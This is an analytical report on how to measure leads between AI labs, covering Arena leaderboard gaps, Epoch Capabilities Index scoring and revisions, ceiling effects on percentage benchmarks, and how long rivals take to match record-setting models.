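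The percentage can also change while the gap stays the same. In the last week of November, the best Chinese model was again 39 points behind the leader, with 1,488 points to Google's 1,527, according to that week's edition of IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Because both scores were higher than in March, the lead was 2.6 per cent. Stanford HAI gives the March lead of closed models over open-weight ones as 3.3 per cent in one place and 3.4 per cent in another, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by the higher score once and by the lower score the other time. The percentages Abiri cites for American and Chinese systems, which fall from nine to two, probably have the same flaw, since the AI Index has expressed Arena gaps this way before.

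United Nations University's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* misstates a second claim from the AI Index. It puts six labs, including China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, within 25 points of each other in March 2026. Stanford HAI's claim covers only four labs, which were 22 points apart: Anthropic (1,503), xAI (1,495), Google (1,494) and OpenAI (1,481). Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic. The confusion probably arose because Stanford HAI's next sentence lists them with the other four as the "top tier". Two other Chinese labs, ByteDance and Z.ai (1,454), scored higher than both Alibaba and DeepSeek.

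Stanford HAI's account of February 2025 is also inconsistent. In one passage, DeepSeek's R1 model is 5 points behind the best American model, while in another, DeepSeek briefly matches and surpasses the top American systems. A 5-point gap gives the higher-rated model an expected win rate of 50.7 per cent, so the discrepancy would matter to hardly any user, but it would matter to an analyst trying to name the record holder on a given day.

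### How a crowded field can still have a leader

Raman and colleagues used a longer stretch of Arena's record, from March 2024 to September 2026, covering 422 models from 59 organisations. Of the 28 categories with scores, they used the eight that were consistently available, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They wanted to know whether competition on a shared leaderboard makes labs alike, either in what their models do well or in their models' overall performance.

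In their theoretical model, each lab invests in several abilities to win more contests. Gaps between labs close in the long run if additional investment brings ever smaller gains and labs improve enough in the areas where they trail. Neither condition has to hold for real companies, so the researchers looked for signs of catching up in the data. They took 106 occasions when one of 12 labs got a new top-rated model. For each category, they compared how far the old model had trailed the best rival with how much the new model improved on the old one.

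The catch-up coefficient was 0.48, so a lab 10 points further behind in a category improved there by an extra 4.8 points, after adjustment for the lab's usual progress in that category and the category's general progress that quarter. The standard error was 0.117, and the coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 labs. It stayed positive in comparisons with the second-best rival, in a split of the releases into two halves, and in separate analyses of 2025 and 2026 (0.455 and 0.849).

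Random error could produce some of this pattern. If unlucky votes make a model's mathematics score too low, the model looks further behind than it is, and its successor appears to improve by more than it did. Correcting for this error reduced the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. The researchers also split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each. Noise alone produced a coefficient of about 0.10, too little to explain the result.

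Raman and colleagues separated a lab's own previous score from the strength of its best rival and found no sign that a stronger rival led to a better new model. The improvements were associated with the lab's own weak spots. A lab whose last model was unusually poor at mathematics, for example, might well fix that even if it had no competitors. The figure of 0.48 therefore does not establish that labs respond to rivals, as they would in a race.

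The field did become more crowded. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leading model and the 10th shrank by 53 per cent, the 20th by 61 per cent and the 50th by 66 per cent, averaged across categories. These percentages, unlike the one for China and the United States, are meaningful, because adding the same number to every score doesn't change the gaps. Some of the crowding could have come from labs entering several models each. In the last week of November 2026, six of the top ten models on the text leaderboard were Anthropic's and three were Google's. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also increased 2.4-fold, and the number within 200 points 1.4-fold.

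A smaller gap between the first and tenth models doesn't show that the top two labs are level, because the leader's margin over its nearest rival can grow at the same time. For example, the leading lab might have 1,300 points, its nearest rival 1,298 and the tenth model 1,240. If the scores two years later are 1,500, 1,475 and 1,472, the gap to the tenth model has fallen by 53 per cent, from 60 points to 28, but the lead has grown from 2 points to 25. Counting the developers within 100 points of the leader doesn't show parity either, since a lab 100 points behind would lose almost two contests in three against the leader.

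The top labs may have spread out during 2026, although the year belongs to a longer period of crowding. In March, the top four labs were 22 points apart. On 22 November, only Google, Meta and Anthropic had models in the top 15, and the 15th model had 1,493 points, so the fourth lab was at least 34 points behind Google.

Raman and colleagues also found that some labs have lasting strengths and weaknesses. For each of 104 pairs of developer and category, they compared the score with what the developer's general level and the category's difficulty would predict. In 29 pairs, the score was on the same side of the prediction in every quarter. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tended to be relatively strong at following instructions and handling longer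 requests. A change in what visitors ask could therefore put a different lab in first place even if no lab released a new model.

The researchers don't claim that leaderboards caused the convergence, because competition and the models developed together. They also note that differences between Arena's categories may not matter to users, although their data do show usage spreading across more developers.

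### The lead during 2026

In mid-November, the top two models on the text leaderboard were 4 points apart, but both were Google's. The top model led the best model from any other lab, Meta's, by 15 points.

The table below shows the top lab's lead over the next lab in copies of two Arena leaderboards, one for text and one for web development, where visitors compare websites and apps built by the models. The March scores come from Stanford HAI, the August scores from Mehr News, the October scores from IT之家's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), and the November scores from IT之家's later editions. The September figure comes from an undated Arena page. It must be from that month because the page includes a model added on 2 September but not the Google model that took first place after joining on 30 September. The page lists only the best models at each price, so a more expensive rival could have been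 closer to the leader than Meta was.

| Date in 2026 | Text: leader and nearest rival | Lead | Web development: leader and nearest rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic, xAI | 8 | not available | |
| 21 August | Anthropic, Meta | 10 | Anthropic, Moonshot | 17 |
| September | Anthropic, Meta | 6 or less | not available | |
| 5–11 October | Google, Anthropic | 18 | Anthropic, OpenAI | 27 |
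| 9–15 November | Google, Meta | 15 | Anthropic, Google | 70 |
| 23–29 November | Google, Meta | 15 | Anthropic, Google | 53 |

In text, even the largest lead gives an expected win rate of less than 53 per cent, so most users would have found the top two labs about equally good all year. Google's lead in October was still statistically clear, at 1,525 points (±9) against Anthropic's 1,507 (±8). An analyst who required a 20-point lead to end parity would find parity throughout, while one who required 12 points would find that it ended when Google's Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 30 September.

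Google led the text leaderboard by 15 points in the same autumn week that Anthropic led the web-development leaderboard by 70. The size of Anthropic's lead was partly an accident of timing, because its top model, Claude Fable 5.2, had only 1,215 votes and a margin of error of 21 points. Two weeks later the model had 2,159 votes and its score had fallen from 1,838 to 1,822, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in Anthropic's lead. Arena's measurements are often least precise just after a release, when new models have few votes.

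The gap also differs on narrower topics within the text leaderboard. For requests about software and IT services, Arena (2026) gives Google 1,549 points and Meta 1,545 on 22 November, a lead of 4 points instead of 15.

OpenAI and Anthropic were level on Epoch AI's index on 5 February. In Arena's March scores, OpenAI's best model was fourth among the labs' best, 22 points behind Anthropic's. By August the gap was 26 points, with OpenAI on 1,482 and Anthropic on 1,508, and OpenAI's best model ranked 18th. Yet OpenAI led Arena's image-generation leaderboard by 45 points that month, and it was still dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. A lab can therefore rank low in everyday chat and still have something dangerous to be careful with.

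### Selective entry and tuning to voters

A lab can raise its rank by choosing which version of a model to enter. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score that put it in second place, but the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version Meta released. Arena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what Arena expected of labs, and it tightened the rules. According to Stanford HAI, critics also suspected Meta of training on benchmark test data, though the company disputed the claims. The released version did far worse, and on 22 November 2026 it ranked 260th, below Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024.

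*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one company. Arena let labs test private versions and make public only the ones they chose, and the paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4. It also found that large labs received much more data from Arena than small developers did. Training on such data improved a model's results on tests resembling Arena, so a high score may partly reflect adaptation to the platform.

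Choosing the best of several tests inflates a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a lab tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of error of 10 points, and keeps the highest result. On average, chance alone will make that result about 8 points too high, which is as large as Anthropic's entire lead in March 2026.

Arena replied that its pre-release testing policy was public and that every lab was welcome to submit more models. It argued that the process was not unfair just because one lab chose to run more tests than another. It also disputed some of the paper's figures. The inflation from lucky votes should fade once the released model has received many public votes, so it matters most for dating leads in the first weeks after a launch. But if a lab tunes a model to please Arena's voters, further votes will confirm the higher score. The resulting lead in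 preference is real, but it may not reflect a lead in capability.

Outsiders can also interfere with a ranking. Raman and colleagues cite earlier work on rigging votes and a study by Huang and co-authors, which found that removing a handful of votes can change which models are on top. Rigging or removing a small number of votes would be enough to reverse a lead of only a few points.

Delays in listing a model can also distort the measured lead. Arena added OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to its coding leaderboard on 10 July 2026 but not to its text leaderboard until 31 July. For those three weeks, the text leaderboard compared Anthropic's newest model with an older one from OpenAI.

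### A leaderboard with different voters

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, runs a preference leaderboard with its own voters. In an undated copy, probably from the winter of 2025–26 given the models on it, the chat version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash are joint first, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with Google's larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, below all three. Arena's voters put the three of these models that can be matched across the two lists in the opposite order. On 22 November 2026, they ranked Gemini 3 Pro 24th, the higher-rated version of Claude Opus 4.5 47th and Gemini 3 Flash 50th.

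The labs' positions differ too. OpenAI shared first place on Scale AI's list but was fourth on Arena in March. Part of the difference is due to timing, because the copy of Scale AI's list doesn't include Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in March. The copy also omits the scores, so it doesn't show how far apart the labs were.

A lab's rank on this leaderboard also depends on which versions of its models are included. Scale AI ranks the chat version of GPT-5.2 joint first, while a version set to medium reasoning effort is 11th. Without the chat version, OpenAI's best entry would have been the older GPT-5 chat model, in about eighth place.

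## Benchmark indices and the capability frontier

On 21 August 2026, Meta was second to Anthropic on Arena's text leaderboard, and OpenAI's best model ranked 18th. Scores from 1 September on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) order the labs very differently, with OpenAI less than a point behind Anthropic and Meta more than six points behind OpenAI. The ECI uses test results instead of voters' preferences, so it more closely measures the capability gap that the race model describes. But its scores are estimates, which Epoch AI revises as new results arrive.

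### How the index combines tests

No single test can rank every model since 2023. Questions that were hard for GPT-4 are trivial for its successors, and labs don't all report results on the same tests. Anson Ho and co-authors set out a way round this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the ECI. They put models and benchmarks on one scale, so that the distance between a model and a benchmark predicts the model's score:

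Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. The slope determines how fast scores rise as ability increases. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 155 should score 73 per cent and one with 160 should score 88 per cent. With a slope of 0.4, the same models should score 88 and 98 per cent. Arena uses a curve of the same shape, but to compare two models rather than a model and a benchmark.

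Nobody can observe ability, difficulty or slope directly, so a program starts with guesses for all three, predicts every score in the data, and adjusts the guesses until the predictions are as close as possible to the real scores. It has to estimate them together because a score of 60 per cent could come from a strong model on a hard test or a weaker model on an easier one, and other results help to show which. As with Arena's ratings, two models can also be compared indirectly, even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

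Shifting the whole ECI scale up or down would not change any predictions, just as on Arena, and neither would doubling all the distances while halving all the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points on the scale, and it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models.

Epoch AI's index draws on more than 50 benchmarks. To estimate the uncertainty in its scores, Epoch AI refits the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. A model's 90 per cent interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its scores across those refits. The interval shows how much a score depends on which results are in the data. It doesn't cover errors that affect all the results, such as test questions that leaked into a model's training data. Selective reporting is another possible source of error, because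 Epoch AI combines its own tests with scores published by developers and benchmark creators.

Like an overall Arena score, a single ability score also doesn't show a model's particular strengths and weaknesses, so a lab's ECI score depends partly on which benchmarks its models were tested on. In the September data, GPT-5.3 Codex, which was built mainly for programming, has an interval six points wide, compared with just over three for Claude Opus 4.6. The GPT-5.3 Codex score may be based on fewer results, or on results that agree less with one another.

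### From points to months

A gap in points is more useful for planning a release when converted to time. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the scores of record-setting reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first of these models appeared in September 2024. Among non-reasoning models, it gained about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

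At 14 points a year, a one-point gap equals about 26 days of progress and a five-point gap equals a little over four months. At 6 points a year, the same gaps equal two months and ten months.

The table below applies the faster rate to each lab's best model in the September data. For comparison, the last column gives the time between the release of the first model from any lab to reach that score and the lab's own release.

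| Lab and best model | ECI | Points behind Claude Fable 5 | Months at 14 points a year | Months from release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
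| DeepSeek, V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9.0 | 6.9 |

For most labs the two methods agree to within a month. Z.ai is the exception because the frontier moves in jumps, while the conversion assumes it rises steadily. The trend line reaches 152 points in late September 2025, but no model scored that high until Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November. Jumps also explain why Alibaba and xAI, only 0.3 points apart, are more than a month apart in the last column. xAI's Grok 4.6 scores just below GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scores just above it and was first matched by GPT-5.4 Pro, a month later.

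Converting a lead in points into months at the trend rate describes how far the frontier has moved, but does not reliably predict how long a particular rival will take to catch up. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, it was 5.8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, or five months at the trend rate. Anthropic passed it 47 days later with Claude Fable 5. A lab that had relied on the conversion to plan five months of extra testing would have lost first place less than a third of the way through.

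The rate of progress is uncertain around the start of the reasoning era because the two trend lines overlap from September 2024 to February 2025. On its release in December 2024, OpenAI's o1 led Google's best model by 7.5 points. That lead equals fifteen months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year, or more than six months at the reasoning-era rate of 14. These rates imply that progress more than doubled in speed, whereas an earlier Epoch AI analysis, using data to December 2025, found a 90 per cent increase and dated the acceleration to April 2024. Anyone applying a threshold of, say, three months to 2024 has to choose between these accounts first.

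Individual models also score well above or below the trend line. For June 2026, Epoch AI's 90 per cent prediction interval for the next record-setting model was eight points wide, equal to nearly seven months of progress. A single strong release is therefore weak evidence of whether the underlying pace has changed.

### Record holders by model and by lab

GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The next-longest lead was o1's, which lasted 98 days. Epoch AI counts 17 models that held the top score after GPT-4, up to June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks.

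Many of the new leading models came from the lab that already held the record, so labs overtook one another less often than that pace suggests. The following recount uses Epoch AI's data and credits each date to the lab with the highest-scoring model. It stops on 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 appeared.

| Lab holding the record | From | Until | Days | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
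| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 29 February 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 9 April 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 25 March 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
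| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 9 June 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |

This gives 16 record-setting models after GPT-4, one fewer than Epoch AI's count, probably because the recount keeps only the best of several models released on the same day. Twelve were OpenAI's, two were Anthropic's and two were Google's. The record passed from one lab to another only eight times. OpenAI held it for 93 per cent of the time from 12 September 2024 to 9 June 2026 (590 of 635 days).

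This count may favour OpenAI because Epoch AI has scores for its Pro models, enhanced versions of its flagships, but not for the closest equivalents from xAI and Google, Grok 4 Heavy and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Without the Pro models, OpenAI's share falls only slightly, to 92 per cent, but the contest looks closer. Grok 4 would have tied with o3 to two decimal places for four weeks in the summer of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 would have led for a week in April 2026, until GPT-5.5 overtook it.

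The share is somewhat more sensitive to small differences in score. On 5 February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex took the record, beating Claude Opus 4.6, released the same day, by 0.3 points. If the two scores had been reversed, Anthropic would have held the record for the next 28 days and OpenAI's share would have been 89 per cent.

OpenAI held the record for most of two years, but counting record holders doesn't measure how large its lead was. A lab can replace its own record because it already has better models waiting, or because a rival is close behind and it needs to release each improvement at once.

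### When a revision changes the leader

Epoch AI periodically refits the whole index, so an old model's score can change long after its release. Most changes are small, but many of the leads are also small. The next table compares three editions of the data.

| Models compared | Data to December 2025 | Data to June 2026 | Data of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 | Anthropic by 0.77 | Anthropic by 1.04 | Anthropic by 0.32 |
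| Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 | Google by 1.96 | OpenAI by 0.32 | OpenAI by 0.25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | not yet released | OpenAI by 0.30 | OpenAI by 1.24 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro and Muse Spark | not yet released | OpenAI by 3.34 | OpenAI by 5.99 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 | not yet released | OpenAI by 0.29 | Anthropic by 0.77 |

The last row determines who held the record in the summer of 2026. In the June data, Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3, so OpenAI keeps first place. In the September data, they score 162.5 and 161.7, which gives Anthropic the record from 9 June until at least 1 September. Over a study period from September 2024 to 1 September 2026, OpenAI holds the record on 82 per cent of days with the September order, but would hold it on 94 per cent if Claude Fable 5 ranked just below GPT-5.5 Pro.

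Claude Fable 5 was released only about a week before the June data ended, so the first estimate of its score probably rested on few results. But a model's score can also change without new results for it. If later models do unexpectedly badly on a benchmark, the benchmark's estimated difficulty may rise, which raises the score of every model that did well on it. Adding a benchmark can also change existing scores, because it changes which abilities count most.

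Revisions can also move two labs in or out of parity without changing the leader. With a one-point threshold, OpenAI and Anthropic were level on 5 February 2026 in the June data but not in the September data. Meta's distance from the frontier at the launch of Muse Spark in April 2026 grew from 3.3 points to 6.0, which at the trend rate is an increase from three months to five.

Epoch AI acknowledges that these are all judgements made afterwards. In the Epoch AI data available around the new year of 2026, Google was in first place, two points above GPT-5.2. That edition had no score for GPT-5.2 Pro, and later editions show OpenAI back in first place from 11 December. The corrected record is better evidence of how capable the models were, but the uncorrected one better reflects what an outsider could have believed at the time, which may matter more for explaining how much a lab tested. Researchers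 who study both need to save old editions before Epoch AI replaces them.

### Overlapping intervals and shared errors

Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. It notes that some leads end because of differences within the confidence intervals, and that several would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Treating two labs as level whenever their intervals overlap would overstate parity, and would do so more than on Arena.

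The earlier calculation for Arena assumed independent errors. That assumption fails for ECI because models are scored on many of the same benchmarks and the program fits all the scores together. If a resampled version of the data makes one benchmark look harder than it is, the scores of all the models that did well on it rise together, so the gaps between them hardly change.

For two scores with margins a and b, the margin on the difference is

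√(a² + b² − 2rab),

where r, the correlation, measures how closely the errors move together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move in step. Suppose two models each have a margin of 3 points and are 2.5 points apart, so their intervals overlap a good deal. With unrelated errors, the margin on the difference is 4.2 points and the lead is unclear. With a correlation of 0.8, it is only 1.9 points, and the lead is larger than its margin.

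Comparing two editions of the data suggests that much of the error is shared across models. In the June data, GPT-5 has an interval of 147.3 to 156.3, although Epoch AI fixes its score at 150. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 11.9 points wide and extends much further above the score than below it. In the September data, GPT-5 has no interval, and the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro has shrunk to 5.9 points. The most likely reason is that Epoch AI now rescales every refit to hold the two fixed models' scores constant, which removes the movement common to all models.

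Narrower intervals alone can end a tie. In the June data, the intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap. In the September data, the upper end for Claude Opus 4.7 is 157.7 and the lower end for GPT-5.5 Pro is 159.0. An analyst who relied on overlap would therefore find a clear lead instead of parity, even though the gap between the models grew by less than a point.

Some gaps are too small to be significant even after accounting for shared errors. Anthropic's 0.77-point lead with Claude Fable 5 would exceed its margin of error only if the errors in the two models' scores had a correlation of at least about 0.97. The two models had also been in the opposite order in June, so it is safer to treat OpenAI and Anthropic as statistically tied on the ECI that summer.

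A better test would be to count how often one model beats the other across the 500 refits. If Claude Fable 5 came out ahead in 300 of them, the labs would be close to parity. If it came out ahead in 490, Anthropic would have a small but well-supported lead. Separate intervals for the two models can't distinguish these cases.

### Why scores with an upper limit converge

Scores on most individual benchmarks are percentages, so they can't exceed 100. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that scores with an upper limit converge whatever happens to capability. The equation behind the ECI shows why. The table applies it to two models on a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, where the leader is always five points more capable than the laggard.

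| Laggard's ability | Laggard's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points below the test's difficulty | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| Equal to the test's difficulty | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 10 points above | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| 20 points above | 98% | 99% | 1 |

At 14 points a year, the laggard would go from the first row to the last in a little over two years. Someone watching only this benchmark would see the gap widen and then close, although the lead in ability never changed.

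Test scores can converge while the gap in ability between labs widens. If the trailing lab's ability is 10 points above the test's difficulty and the leader's is 20 above, they score 88 and 98 per cent. If the trailing lab then gains 10 points of ability and the leader gains 20, the gap in ability doubles, but the gap in scores falls from ten percentage points to less than two.

A narrowing gap on a percentage scale is therefore weak evidence of parity unless both scores are well below the limit. Comparing failure rates helps for a while. In the table's last row, the trailing model still fails more than twice as often as the leader, as in the row above. Eventually most of the remaining failures may come from faulty questions, and then neither comparison is very informative about the models.

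The ECI has no upper limit, so it avoids this problem as long as it includes benchmarks that are still hard for the best models, which means adding harder ones as models improve. If two labs' models scored nearly full marks on every benchmark, their scores would provide little evidence of whether one was slightly or far more capable than the other.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that each benchmark belongs to an era. The ECI equation gives a rough estimate of how long an era lasts. With a slope of 0.2, scores climb from 10 to 90 per cent over about 22 points of ability, which takes the frontier 19 months at the current trend. With a slope of 0.4, the same climb takes just over nine months. A steeper benchmark better separates two nearly equal models, but it goes out of date sooner.

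GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are about 36 points apart on the ECI. A benchmark with a slope of 0.2 on which GPT-4 scored 50 per cent would give Claude Fable 5 about 99.9 per cent, so it could not separate the leading labs of 2026. To compare parity in 2023 with parity in 2026, an analyst has to link several generations of tests through models that took tests from more than one generation. The ECI does this, but its scores for older models are imprecise. In the September data, GPT-4 led for a year until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point, but GPT-4's interval is more than nine points wide.

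### Other composites and single tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines a chosen set of tests into its Intelligence Index. On the same day in February 2026, this index ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, while the ECI, another reasonable composite, had GPT-5.3 Codex slightly ahead.

Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces the tests in its index and gives the index a new version number. This keeps the index useful as old tests become too easy, but it can change the lead even when no lab has released a new model. Suppose an index averages two tests. Model A scores 95 and 60, and model B scores 94 and 50, so A leads by 5.5 points. If a harder test replaces the first one, and A scores 10 on it while B scores 30, B leads by 5 points. Anyone using such an index to date periods of parity should compare scores only within one version or recalculate old scores with the new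 tests.

*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) introduced a new version of the index on 7 September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on this version with 53 points each.

Scores were much less even that week on a single test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In July it had scored Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2 per cent (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra tied with a different model on the Artificial Analysis index, which could explain part of the contrast.

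A modest gap in general ability can also produce a wide gap on one test. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra about 167 on the ECI, roughly five points more than Claude Opus 5. On the ECI's curve, the two models would score about 63 and 30 per cent on a benchmark with a slope of 0.25. The scores differ this much because both models are in the middle of the test's range, where small gains in ability affect the score most.

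The same curve doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3's earlier results, however. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent in the spring, and fitting the rise to 30.2 per cent with Claude Opus 5 would require a slope of nearly 0.7. Some of that progress was probably specific to the test.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects it to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. That 37-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Only the standard harness gives a fair comparison between labs, though the other harness may be closer to what OpenAI's customers can get from the model.

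METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no upper limit, so it should be able to show a growing lead that percentages hide. But the length of METR's tasks limits what it can measure in practice. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least that level. METR's tasks therefore could not reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from a rival lab's model with one of 60.

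## Release dates and the time rivals take to catch up

Release dates are easier to collect than test scores, and they stay useful however good the models become. But the number of days between two launches is evidence of parity only if those are the right launches to compare, and three different intervals are easy to confuse.

### Three intervals that look alike

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The gap between rivals' releases was six days, from Google's launch to Anthropic's. But Claude Opus 4.5 scores almost four points below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, so Anthropic had not caught up. GPT-5.2 was the first rival model to equal Gemini 3 Pro, so the time to match was 23 days. OpenAI had launched GPT-5.1 on 13 November, so the interval between its own releases was 28 days.

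Of these, only the time to match depends on how good the models are. GPT-5.1 scores slightly below GPT-5, which OpenAI launched three months earlier. A lab can release models often without getting closer to the leader, for example if the new ones are cheaper or faster but no better.

A short gap between rivals' launches is weak evidence of a close race, because the labs launch so often. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from four labs between the start of 2026 and 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and seven from Meta. OpenAI's three rivals launched 30 models in those 322 days. If their dates were random, each OpenAI launch would have about a 9 per cent chance of falling on the same day as a rival's, and a 24 per cent chance of falling within a day of one. Over 14 launches, one shared date would be normal. Labs often launch several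 models together, which lowers these odds, and they tend to avoid weekends, which raises them. The two launches on 5 February 2026 were minutes apart, which is harder to attribute to chance, but even that suggests only that one lab was watching the other.

### Times to match since GPT-4

The table below shows how long rivals took to match record scores on the ECI, calculated from Epoch AI's June 2026 data. A rival's model counts as a match if it scores at least as high. The third column shows how long each model held the top score before any other model, including one from the same lab, passed it.

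| Record-setting model | Released | Days at the top | First rival to equal it | Time to match (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 | GPT-4 Turbo | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 38 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 | o1-mini | 84 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
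| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 22 | o3 | 22 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 55 | Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 42 | Gemini 3 Pro | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
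| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | at least 54 | none by 16 June | at least 54 |

The two counts differ when a lab surpasses its own top model. o1 spent 98 days at the top and GPT-5 only 61, but OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5. No rival equalled GPT-5 until Gemini 3 Pro arrived after 103 days, so GPT-5 stayed ahead of other labs' models for longer than o1 did.

OpenAI held the record continuously from December 2025 until at least June 2026, though Anthropic matched GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro within 56 to 84 days of launch. OpenAI kept the record because it had already released a better model each time Anthropic matched the previous one.

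GPT-4 Turbo, o1-mini and o3-pro also set records. Rivals must have taken at least as long to match each model as it stayed at the top, and no longer than OpenAI kept the record from its release. That gives 34 to 72 days for GPT-4 Turbo, 96 to 194 for o1-mini and 58 to 161 for o3-pro. Whatever the true values within these ranges, the median for all 17 records is between 58 and 84 days. The median time a model stayed at the top, according to Epoch AI, is about seven weeks, so rivals usually took longer to catch up than the turnover of leading models suggests.

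Individual times to match are fragile because many depend on fractions of a point. GPT-5.3 Codex has a time to match of 70 days in the June data. In Epoch AI's data from late May, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.7 points higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which shortens the time to match to 14 days and gives Google the record for two weeks. If an analyst treats scores within one point as equal, Claude Opus 4.6 matched GPT-5.3 Codex on the day both came out. The 23-day match between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 is also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, GPT-5.2 is two points behind, and Google's record is still unmatched.

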